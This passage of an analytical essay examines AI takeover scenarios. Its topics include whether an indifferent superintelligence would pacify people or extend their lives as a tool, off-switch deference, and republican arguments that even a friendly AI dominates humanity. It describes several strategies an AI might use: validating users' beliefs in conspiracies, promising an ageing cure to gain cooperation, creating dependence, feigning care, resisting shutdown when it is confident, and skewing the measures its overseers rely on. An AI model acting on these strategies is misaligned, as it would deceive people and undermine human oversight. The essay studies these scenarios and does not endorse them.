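Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Training a model directly on these ratings would probably reward some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues worry about.

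They also tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not reduce the number of disempowering answers, or increase it by much. The ratings may create an incentive, but they found little sign in this test that the usual training method amplifies it.

None of these studies found an AI trying to keep a population stable. In some of the flagged conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe in plots against them, and some of those users then confronted the supposed conspirators or broke off relationships. Training a system to win approval can therefore leave people more agitated and harder to predict, which an AI that needed people to be quiet would have reason to avoid.

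### When an AI would gain from people's independence

An AI has less reason to manage people if it is unsure of its goal and can learn more about that goal from their corrections. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is good for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

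Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the human always chooses correctly, the payoffs are:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the robot only when the action would do harm. If the robot had first persuaded the human to approve everything, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting at once. So a robot that is uncertain in this way gains from people who are well informed and free to disagree, even though they are harder to predict.

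The advantage shrinks if people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

and it beats acting at once as long as e is below 0.4. A more confident robot is less tolerant of mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure will not wait for anyone who might be wrong.

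Sometimes we would want an AI to stop a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will let a human of limited rationality decide whether to switch it off only if the robot is uncertain what the human wants.

These results give little reason to expect an indifferent AI to defer to people. Uncertainty leads an AI to defer only if what people want is part of the goal it is uncertain about. The robot in the game waits because its goal is to do what is good for the human, and it can learn about that from the human's decision. If an AI's goal is to calculate digits of pi, it can't learn which digits are correct from a person's objection to its plans. It could be uncertain about many things and still treat the objection only as an obstacle.

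### When people stop affecting the AI's plans

An AI would also stop managing people if their behaviour no longer made a difference to it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would want to become independent of humans, with supply chains and factories that it fully controls. If the AI running the electricity grid no longer had human customers, it would not matter to it when people cooked dinner, and it would stop offering discounts.

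An indifferent AI might therefore manage people only temporarily, though it would do so for longer if they could still build a rival. Even after it stopped, it might not leave them in peace, since it might still want their land.

### Losing influence without anyone intending it

People could become dependent and quiet even if no AI gained from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), as Sharma and colleagues summarise it, argues that increasingly capable AIs will outcompete people for roles in the economy, culture and other systems society depends on. As people become less central to these systems, they lose the ability to keep the systems in line with human values.

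Suppose a newspaper replaces its reporters with AI to save money, and a bank does the same with its loan officers. Reporters can refuse to print a lie and loan officers can object to an unfair rule, and these checks disappear when the people leave. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the public's loss of influence is a side effect, because neither company wants it and neither company's AI gains from it.

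Sharma and colleagues expect an earlier stage in which people who work with AI assistants outcompete people who work alone. If the assistants' judgements gradually replace their users' judgements, important work could reflect people's values less and less, even while people are still officially doing it.

A comfortable and docile public is therefore weak evidence that an AI is deliberately managing people. Anyone trying to prevent this outcome can remove an AI's incentive to manage the public by changing its goal, but that does nothing about competition that pushes every company in the same direction.

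### Choosing a guardian

People might also hand over control on purpose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", a system that would watch and police people to protect humanity from its own mistakes. Its job would include stopping people from doing certain dangerous things, and it would have a reason to keep them alive whether or not they were useful. But *The Veto Variable* points out that an AI with the goal of human welfare could still overrule people, even though that goal rules out destroying them.

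Whether that would wrong the people who had agreed to it is a separate question. One practical difference is that an indifferent AI stops managing people when it no longer gains from doing so, while a guardian may never have a reason to stop, because people can always find new ways to endanger themselves.

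## Whether life extension would serve as a tool of stability

The idea that an uncaring superintelligence would lengthen people's lives to keep them stable circulates informally, and it has no standard source. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI does not care about people for their own sake.
2. What people do still affects its goals.
3. Long, healthy lives make people more productive, more predictable or quieter.
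4. Extending lives uses fewer resources than other ways of getting the same result.
5. The AI would therefore extend people's lives as a tool.

The closest published version of this idea is a remark by Thompson, whose model of a superintelligence that taxes people came up earlier. Thompson says that if such an AI enslaved people and were patient, it would give its "human assets" healthcare, food and education whenever this increased what it could extract from them in the long run. The AI's aim in this case would be to increase output rather than keep people calm, and Thompson is referring to ordinary healthcare, not an end to ageing.

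An informal essay, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, imagines an AI that realises that it and humans depend on each other. The AI might then stop the spread of nuclear weapons and dangerous research on viruses, so that both survive. That would be a reason to preserve humanity, but not necessarily to extend individual lives, because humanity can last a very long time even if people die at 80.

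### Longer lives and output

Economists disagree about whether longer lives make people richer. Cervellati and Sunde describe two studies with opposite results. Acemoglu and Johnson found in 2007 that higher life expectancy mainly makes the population grow faster and lowers income per person. Lorentzen, McMillan and Wacziarg found in 2008 that it leads to faster economic growth.

The second result would leave less for an AI that lives off what people produce. Suppose 100 people each produce 10 units a year and need 8 to live on, so the AI can take at most 200. If longer lives raise the population to 120 and cut output per person to 9, total output rises from 1,000 to 1,080, but the AI can take at most 120.

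A treatment for ageing might benefit the AI more than the kind of medical progress made in the past would. Much of that progress saved people from infections early in life, which added children as well as workers. Ending ageing would add years of healthy adulthood, so the AI would get more work from people it had already fed and trained.

### Whether long-lived people are easier to predict

Scientists are useful for studying how people change over a long career because each paper they publish lists the dated work it drew on. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scholars by Haochuan Cui and colleagues. As scholars got older, they became better at connecting ideas that nobody had connected before, but less likely to replace old ideas with new ones. The average age of the work they cited rose by about a month with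 each year of their careers. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers, told the University of Pittsburgh's news site, Pittwire (2026), that older people "are just creative differently".

If new combinations of familiar ideas are easier to forecast than ideas that overturn a field, this would make long-lived people more predictable. But the result depends on a disputed measure. For any paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it without citing its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

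D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a score of 0.33 from three later papers if two cite it without its references and one cites both. They also found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Researchers in all three countries had been publishing for a little over five years on average. They suspect that the index partly reflects citation habits in small or underfunded research systems. If so, the decline in scores with age may also partly reflect a change in citation habits.

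The decline also varies a great deal between people. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, used the same index but separated scientists who keep moving into new fields from those who stay in a few. They modelled the number of fields F that a scientist has worked in after N papers as

F ∝ N<sup>β</sup>

Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, which means his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, it grew by about 17%. Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, those with a high β were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were early in theirs. Living longer therefore need not make people set in their ways, although Lin and colleagues also find that scientists with a high β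 have become rarer over the past century.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, have better evidence, which does not rely on the disruption index. They studied small areas of biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died while still active, and compared them with similar areas whose leading scientists lived. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by outsiders rose by 8.6%. Outsiders' most influential papers, those that ended up among the most cited 1%, rose by about 38%.

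Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. Many of the deaths were sudden, so it is unlikely that the areas were already changing for some other reason. If these scientists had lived for another 200 years, outsiders might have stayed away much longer.

This supports the third premise in one respect, since long lives would help keep existing leaders and their ideas in place. But a superintelligence that had just taken over might not want to preserve them. Lin and colleagues found that scientists tend to keep relying on work they came across early in their careers. If people hold on to their early political ideas in the same way, those who remembered governing themselves might go on wanting to for centuries. Children born after the takeover would never have known anything else, so an AI that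 wanted people to accept its rule might do better to let the older generation die.

### Age and unrest

Young people protest more, at least in Africa, where most of the recent evidence comes from. *Do Youth Bulges Affect Voting and Protesting?* (Kumove and Dyrstad, 2025) found that people become less likely to protest as they get older, even after allowing for differences between periods. *Youth bulges and political participation in sub-Saharan Africa* (Kumove, Dyrstad and Sakor, 2025) used surveys from 39 countries between 1999 and 2021 and found that voting fell and protest increased as the share of young people rose.

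The link between a population's age and armed conflict is weaker. An analyst writing for New Security Beat, who has long argued that young populations are prone to conflict, now accepts that age predicts it less reliably than it first seemed to. The type of conflict also matters, as do a country's history and fighting in neighbouring countries. O'Hara's *The Age of Peace* gives the example of the former Yugoslavia, where relatively mature populations fought for years.

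None of this shows what people would do if they grew older without ageing. A treatment for ageing would lead older people to protest again if physical ailments are what keep them at home, but not if they stay at home because they have jobs, houses and families to lose.

Very long lives would also give people more to lose. Bostrom has estimated that people who kept the death rate of healthy young adults would live about 1,400 years on average. Someone with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of death gives up about five months of life on average, while someone with 1,400 years left gives up 14 years. Violent revolt would therefore be much less attractive to people who expected to live that long.

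Prison might deter people with extended lives less, because a ten-year sentence would take only 0.7% of their remaining life, compared with a quarter for someone who has 40 years left. They would also gain more from a successful revolt, since they would otherwise spend centuries under a ruler that never grew old.

People who lived longer would also have more time to prepare. Savings that return 3% a year grow about fourfold in 50 years and about 370-fold in 200. If the AI let people keep property, some might eventually be able to pay for a rival AI. Others could spend decades learning how the first AI's systems worked. People who witnessed an injustice could still be alive to remember it a thousand years later.

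Some historical evidence suggests that longer lives can increase conflict. *Population and Conflict* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2020) shows that medical advances in the 1940s raised life expectancy most in countries where infectious disease had killed the most people. Those countries then had larger increases in population and, later, in social conflict. There was a similar effect within Mexico. *Population and Civil War* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that more people were probably competing for scarce resources. An AI could avoid this by limiting births, but people might resent the limit, and the AI would need some way to enforce it.

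### Bismarck's insurance

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, tried something close to what the argument describes. In 1878 his government banned most of the socialist party's activities. In the 1880s it introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, which Bismarck hoped would "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed".

In *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, Kersting (2025) tested whether Bismarck's health insurance reform reduced support for the socialists. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had health insurance through guilds, firms or other local schemes, so the reform expanded coverage more in some constituencies than in others. Kersting compared how these constituencies voted in seven elections between 1874 and 1890, adjusting for the shift towards the socialists that was happening anyway in places with more blue-collar workers.

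The socialists gained more votes where the reform had insured more new workers. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of newly insured workers explains about 80% of the average rise in the socialist vote between the elections just before and just after the reform. The parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose votes. By 1890 the socialists had more votes than any other party, and their success was one of the main reasons Bismarck lost office.

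But the party also became more moderate. Some of its members helped run insurance funds, and its representatives in parliament became more willing to compromise. Kersting found no sign that the party's radical wing explained its gains, since the socialists did not do better where people subscribed to the radicals' illegal newspaper. Kersting treats the evidence about moderation as suggestive. Some historians partly credit the insurance with preventing a socialist revolution in imperial Germany.

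Whether this counts as a success depends on what a ruling AI fears. An AI that feared new laws against it would not want to strengthen the party most likely to pass them. If it feared only sabotage or revolution, it might think the protection had been worthwhile.

Other autocratic governments seem to have had better results with pensions. *The Autocratic Welfare State* covers 140 countries, with records going back to the 1880s, and finds that pension programmes make autocracies less likely to break down. It argues that this is because pensions go to groups whose support the regime needs, and because they make the regime's promises of future payments believable. For example, a soldier who is owed 20 more years of pension has a good reason to want the regime to survive.

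On this explanation, people stay loyal because they don't want to lose future payments. Life extension would work the same way only if the AI could take it away. A treatment that people needed every year would give them a strong reason to keep the AI in power, but a single injection that worked permanently would not.

### Cheaper ways to keep people useful or quiet

Even if long lives make people more useful to the AI, it could still get new workers by letting people have children. Suppose it uses 1 unit of resources a year to keep each person alive, and people spend 20 years growing up, 45 working and 15 retired. It then uses 80 units per person for 45 years of work, or about 1.78 units per year of work.

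If the AI ended ageing and people lived for 1,000 years, they could work for 980 of them. With a treatment that uses t units a year, each year of work would require

(1,000 / 980) × (1 + t) ≈ 1.02(1 + t)

This is less than 1.78 if t is below about 0.74, so ending ageing could be worthwhile even if the treatment used more than half as many resources as everything else a person needs. The AI would spend fewer resources on raising children and keep workers with centuries of experience.

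But nothing in the AI's goals would require it to support retired people. If it killed workers at 65, it would use 65 units for 45 years of work, or about 1.44 units per working year. Ending ageing would then be better only if t were below about 0.42. The AI would also have to consider what younger workers would do once they found out.

An AI that only needed people to be quiet would have much easier options than extending their lives. It could discourage births, since a smaller population would need less food and could cause less trouble. It could also sedate people or lock them up, which would require feeding and guarding them but not solving the biology of ageing. If these people produced nothing, each extra year of life would only add to their upkeep.

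The fourth premise is most plausible when the AI needs several things from people at once. Engineers who run a power station have to be alert, skilled and willing to cooperate. Sedating them would make them useless, and training replacements would take years. Few people have jobs like that, and an AI might extend the lives of those few while doing nothing for everyone else.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful. It argues that goods and services would not be scarce for a superintelligence, so if it decided to keep humanity at all, it would have no reason not to do so as perfectly as the resources it had set aside allowed. But the perfect way to keep people would depend on the AI's reason for keeping them. If it wanted a reserve of caretakers in case its robots failed, the best arrangement might be a store of frozen embryos and machines to raise them.

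### Zoo animals and farm animals

How long animals live in human care depends heavily on why humans keep them. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared wild and zoo populations of 59 mammal species. In 84% of the species they analysed, animals lived longer in zoos. They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that survived their first year had died, so the comparison leaves out first-year deaths, including those of some young males that zoos kill.

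Species with short, fast-paced lives in the wild gained the most lifespan in zoos, which protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Animals with naturally long lives gained less, and female elephants live longer in the wild than in zoos. All the carnivores lived longer in zoos, although carnivores are more prone to abnormal behaviour in captivity.

Keepers can take a long time to learn how to extend an animal's life. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* covers four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Before 1990, all of them except polar bears lived about as long in zoos as in the wild. Their life expectancies in zoos are now roughly 1.7 to 3.6 times higher than in the wild.

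A longer life may not be a healthier one. Male king penguins in zoos live to a median age of 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild, because they have no predators and plenty of food and medical care. But according to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, chemical marks on their DNA suggest that they age faster than wild ones.

Zoos are an imperfect comparison for an indifferent AI, since many keepers care about the animals. Zoos also need live animals to attract visitors. Farmers, by contrast, often have an incentive to end animals' lives early. They slaughter chickens raised for meat at a few weeks old, although chickens can live for years. Most dairy cows are slaughtered after a few years of milking, although they could live for well over a decade.

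A farmer may replace a cow that is still profitable. Suppose she would bring in $900 next year after expenses, while a younger cow in the same stall would average $1,000 a year after expenses, including the cost of raising her. The farmer earns more by sending the older cow to slaughter. So being useful isn't enough to keep an animal alive if another would be more useful in its place.

A cheap cure for ageing might lead farmers to keep dairy cows alive longer, because a cow that stayed at her most productive would be worth keeping. It would not lengthen the lives of broiler chickens, because farmers raise them for meat and have to kill them to get it. Similarly, an AI that wanted years of work from people would have a reason to treat them for ageing. If it wanted only their memories or a scan of their brains, it would have no further use for them once it had a good copy.

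### When an AI could end ageing but still need people

The second and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. An AI that could end ageing with few resources would have to be extremely good at biology and engineering. It could probably also design robots to do people's work, and then people's conduct would matter much less to it. The argument is strongest for a period when the AI can deliver cures but still needs people to run its power stations and factories.

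Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need human workers, or whether it would need them at all. Life-extending treatment would be less worthwhile if that period were short. Suppose that workers' ages are spread evenly over a 45-year career and that new workers keep arriving at the usual rate. If the AI needs people for another ten years, about 22% of its present workers would otherwise retire in that time. Treatment would let those workers work five extra years on average, adding about 11% to the total amount of work. If the AI needs people for only two more years, treatment would add about 2%.

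People who could build a rival AI would remain a threat even after robots had taken over all the work. But the superintelligence could deal with that threat more directly by guarding the computers those people would need than by extending human lives.

An AI might gain more from promising a cure for ageing than from delivering one. People would put up with a great deal from an AI they expected to deliver the cure next year, and it could build its robots while they waited. It would probably have to treat some people early on to be believed. Once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it would have no reason to treat the rest.

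These problems make the argument a poor prediction about superintelligence in general, but it would hold for an AI that needed skilled people for decades, could treat ageing with few resources, and could stop the treatment if people turned against it.

### Signs of care

If an AI began to extend people's lives, the treatment itself would be only weak evidence of its motive. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the AI cares about them. Suppose also that a caring AI would extend their lives 95% of the time, while an indifferent one that still needed them would do so 60% of the time. Seeing the treatment should then raise their estimate only to about 28%. They might learn more from the terms on which the AI offers it.

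If the AI withdrew life extension from people who went on strike or criticised it, that would suggest it was using the treatment to control them. But care can also come with conditions. A good doctor may refuse a liver transplant to a patient who is still drinking heavily. Guaranteeing treatment for life wouldn't prove that the AI cares either, because it could do so to win people's trust and get them to work harder. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own powers so that their subjects will invest more, and that a superintelligence might commit itself to fixed limits on what it takes for the same reason.

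People could also ask whether the AI had made them more dependent on it than necessary. Grünewald (2022) found in *Power consolidation with welfare designs?* that when governments first introduced pensions, nondemocratic ones were more likely to choose social insurance. Grünewald argues that this design is best suited to binding citizens to the state and directing benefits to groups the regime needs. An AI could create dependence by supplying each dose of a drug itself and keeping the method secret instead of publishing instructions for making it. Dependence alone isn't suspicious, since people with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day whatever its makers' motives. It would be more worrying if the AI could have offered a lasting cure and chose not to.

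Another sign is whether the treatment reaches people who have no influence. Bismarck's health insurance covered industrial workers, who were the socialists' main voters, but left out farm labourers. *The Autocratic Welfare State* reports that autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but their pensions covered fewer kinds of people. An AI that treated power-station engineers but ignored subsistence farmers would show a similar pattern.

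Suppose a caring AI would treat people without influence 90% of the time and an indifferent one only 10%. Seeing them treated would raise the earlier estimate that the AI cares from 28% to 78%. But an indifferent AI might realise that people were watching for this. If it treated people without influence 80% of the time to look caring, the estimate would rise only to 31%.

The best evidence of an AI's motive for extending lives would come after people had stopped being useful to it. An indifferent AI would then have little reason to continue the treatment, but by then people could probably do nothing if it stopped. They might not even know they were no longer useful, since an AI could be keeping them in reserve or hoping to trade them. Before that point, they could look at how it treated individuals who could neither work nor cause trouble, such as people with severe dementia. Even this could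 mislead them, because looking after people who can no longer work reassures those who still can.

A benefit can be real whatever the motive behind it. Earlier research cited by Kersting found that Bismarck's insurance raised workers' life expectancy, mainly through better medical care, even though he wanted their political loyalty. Thompson quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. The motive matters more when a benefit has to be renewed. Workers whom the insurance had helped recover from an illness were still healthy after Bismarck lost office. A lasting cure for ageing could likewise keep working after the AI had lost its reason for providing it, but people who needed a new dose every year would depend on the AI continuing to find them useful.

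## What people lose under a benevolent or merely useful master

People who live long, healthy lives under a superintelligence might still have lost something, whatever its reason for looking after them. Imagine Ines, who is 340 years old and as fit as she was at 30. She makes pottery in Lisbon and can change her job, her friends or her city whenever she likes. But the AI that cured ageing forbids anyone to build a powerful computer, have more than one child a century or leave the solar system. Anyone can write to the AI about these rules and get a courteous reply, but people cannot change them, alone or together.

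### Four kinds of autonomy

Whether Ines is autonomous depends on what the word means, and one meaning is having real options. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover every possibility and are up to the person choosing. Ines has more options than anyone alive today, since she could make pots for a century and then train as a surgeon. The rules remove a few, including the chance to have a large family, which many people care about deeply. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls losing the power to build a flourishing life "incapacitation", and Ines has not lost that power.

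Autonomy can also mean choosing for one's own reasons. Sharma and colleagues, who studied chatbot conversations, argue that an AI risks disempowering people whenever it substitutes its value judgements for theirs, even if its intentions are good. We can't tell from Ines's daily routine whether this has happened to her. Her routine would look the same if the AI had chosen what she read and whom she met so that she would grow fond of pottery and lose interest in politics.

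For philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), freedom means not being dominated. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "domination" to the Latin *dominus*, a master, and notes that writers often treat slavery as the most obvious case. The AI dominates Ines because it could close her workshop tomorrow and nobody could stop it.

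Finally, a group is autonomous if its members decide together on the rules they live under. Bales calls it "disenfranchisement" when humanity as a whole loses this autonomy, so that people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Ines and her neighbours are disenfranchised even if Portugal's parliament still meets and passes laws about parks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence. They count this disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

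Domination and disenfranchisement can occur separately. In one of Bales's scenarios, AIs take the rest of the galaxy but leave Earth to humans because humans have such destructive weapons. People then govern themselves on Earth but have no say over almost everything that happens elsewhere. Conversely, a town can govern itself democratically while the majority bullies a few residents.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

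In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that people might never regain control once computers had it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should want to be free.
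2. Nobody is free while another agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates someone if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that person is in a position to make.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have this capacity over everyone.
5. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second and third premises come from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. Interference is arbitrary in his sense if the agent can interfere at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax interferes with people, but it is not arbitrary if they can challenge it and remove the government that imposed it. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

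Many people reject the second premise. They hold that you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want, a view known as negative liberty. By that standard Ines is almost completely free. Republicans answer that power affects people even when nobody uses it. In an example from *Digital Domination* (2025), a slave who expects to be punished for displeasing his master adjusts his behaviour in advance, so the master controls him without interfering. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence for the same reason, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

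This answer is convincing when people are afraid, but less so if Ines has 300 years of evidence that the AI never punishes its critics and writes it rude letters without hesitation. The AI's power then has no effect on her behaviour. Republicans would still call her unfree, and defenders of negative liberty would ask what she has lost. If she values being someone who answers to nobody, she has lost something, but not everyone will care about that as much as Sparrow does.

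### Why kindness does not answer the argument

Sparrow argues that the fourth premise holds even for a friendly AI that would interfere only when this was good for people. Its interference would still be arbitrary, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only when the people under it can resist it, and an AI's good intentions don't enable Ines to resist it.

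The AI might instead ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this would help, but not enough. A government has to give its citizens reasons they accept, and they have to be able to stop it when they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would have no remedy if it stopped consulting them.

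Engineers could also try to build an AI that was unable to want to harm people. Sparrow accepts that this might preserve freedom, whereas an AI that could turn on people but never wanted to would still dominate them. But he doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that the resulting machine would count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong.

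These replies do not refute Sparrow's fourth premise. His conclusion needs more support, because domination could be bad without being worse than everything a friendly AI could prevent. He concedes that people might have good reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Whether the argument also counts against God

Luck (2024) replies in the same journal, in *Freedom, AI and God*, that Sparrow's argument would equally imply that people should not want God to exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could prevent it. Anyone who hopes God exists therefore has to find a relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence, or reject one of the premises.

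Luck finds no relevant difference between AI and God in any of Sparrow's replies. If an AI's kindness does not remove its power to interfere, God's perfect goodness does not either. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove God from power. People also cannot meet God as an equal, and Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow doubts that machines that cannot want to do harm are agents, but a perfectly good God cannot want to do harm either, and philosophers usually regard God as an agent.

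A more obvious difference is that God is good by definition in the version Luck discusses, while an AI's goodness would be its developers' best guess. This probably explains why many people would welcome God and fear the AI. The difference doesn't help Sparrow, though, because he says an AI would dominate people even if they had a guarantee of its good behaviour. It also matters that people can choose whether to build an AI, because that makes them responsible for the result, but the AI would dominate them just as much if they had no choice.

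Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists already do. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he did not want there to be a God, and suspected that many people shared his discomfort with cosmic authority. Luck's comparison therefore challenges only people who would be glad if God existed.

Luck thinks those people should reject the first premise, at least as a demand for as much freedom as possible. He imagines decadent future humans who decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. A friendly AI that cannot act against human interests would let them do it, while one that can would stop them. The second AI dominates humanity, but its future is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a well-motivated agent can still step in when this is right. He compares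 this with parents, who must be able to overrule their children to look after them properly.

The example works, but partly because the humans in it are about to dominate everybody else. A republican who also counted the aliens' freedom could want someone to stop the attack without valuing freedom any less. The example also justifies a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than a power to decide how many children Ines may have. The comparison with parents is weaker still, as Luck partly acknowledges. Children grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents, but Ines has been an adult for over 300 years and no court has authority over the AI.

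Luck's defence covers only a master that interferes for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be one. An indifferent AI would interfere whenever doing so served its goals, so his argument doesn't make its power acceptable.

### Whether a stronger mind has to coerce weaker ones

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a less worried view of such power. It assumes that AIs would care at least slightly about humanity, and it compares a superintelligence that shapes the world to physics. Physical laws govern every detail of people's lives without coercing their will, and a superintelligence could similarly aim not to coerce people. It could let them and their societies develop in their own way because they were already there, even if it could make something better from the same matter. It could also leave some problems unsolved so that people still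 had meaningful challenges.

According to the essay, people would permanently lose most of the universe's resources. With only a small share of them, humans could never grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs, and in the extremely distant future they would run out of energy sooner. Ines might not mind the loss for a very long time.

The case is stronger because so many people live under the power of other humans. Republicans distinguish domination by the state from domination by private individuals, such as violent husbands and abusive employers. A superintelligence could end nearly all private domination and most human tyranny. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. For someone who now fears the secret police, living under a restrained AI might be a large gain in freedom, even by republican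 standards.

But an AI, unlike gravity, can change its rules whenever it chooses, including in response to what people say, so people have a reason to flatter it. It could remove that reason by making itself permanently unable to change the rules or add to them. It would then lack arbitrary power over Ines and so no longer dominate her. But she and everyone else would be stuck with whatever it had decided, including its mistakes, and would still have no power to govern themselves.

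A good ruler might instead follow what people would want if they understood their situation better. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI the goal of fulfilling humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This could go well, but most people want a good deal of control over their lives and their future. If they still wanted it after learning everything relevant, an AI that served their wishes would have to give up most of its power, perhaps keeping only enough to prevent catastrophes. People might also decide on reflection that they preferred a guardian, but if only a superintelligence could work out what they would decide, they would have to take the AI's word for it.

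### Courts, elections and exit

People already live under powers they cannot overrule. In a country with ten million voters, one person's vote almost never decides an election, and nobody can repeal a law alone. Ines might therefore seem no worse off than a citizen of an ordinary democracy.

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. For the people to be free from domination by their government, they must have the power to resist it. But a people with that much power could also dominate any individual, so either the government or the people dominates each citizen.

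If Simpson is right, being dominated by an AI does not in itself distinguish Ines from anyone else. But domination comes in degrees. To oppress one person, a population has to agree to do it, and its members have different interests and may fear being next, whereas a superintelligence needs nobody's agreement. A democratic majority can also be persuaded, so an ordinary citizen's influence extends well beyond a single vote. Even if Ines persuaded all her neighbours, the rules would not change.

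*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why the usual checks would work badly against a superintelligence. Central bankers know far more about monetary policy than most politicians, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers in public with help from their own economists, and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. All of them require overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. A legislature that could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning, or tell what its decisions had caused, would lose all of these checks at once.

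Rost generously assumes that the AI has a limited mandate from a constitution, tries to fulfil it, and needs regular reauthorisation. Even so, Rost expects the limits to wear away. Legislatures would hand over more responsibilities because the AI did them well, and it would exceed its mandate in emergencies and keep the extra powers afterwards. Ancient Rome sometimes appointed a dictator for up to six months to deal with a crisis. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC, but he was one man in a society that expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. People could do little to punish a superintelligence.

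People might keep some oversight of an AI. They could judge it by its results where these are easy to see, just as they can notice whether they are ill without understanding medicine. Rost also suggests having several AIs check one another, which would work only if they did not find it easier to cooperate at people's expense. But an AI could influence the measures people used to judge it, and noticing a failure would be of limited use if people could not replace the AI responsible.

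The ability to leave might matter more than courts or elections. A citizen who dislikes a country's laws can sometimes move to another, although poverty and border controls stop many people. If a single AI controlled the whole solar system, people would have nowhere else to go unless it let them emigrate. They would need its permission at first, but a colony that travelled far enough for the expansion of space to put it beyond the AI's reach would be free for good. An AI that allowed this would be giving up real power, and Ines's AI has forbidden it.

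### What contentment shows

Suppose Ines says she is happy and doesn't want to change the rules. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he is right, Ines's life could lack something important even though she feels content.

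People may be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and only about half wanted to leave. Most wanted to stay if their real life would be in prison. This suggests that people value reality, but not above everything else.

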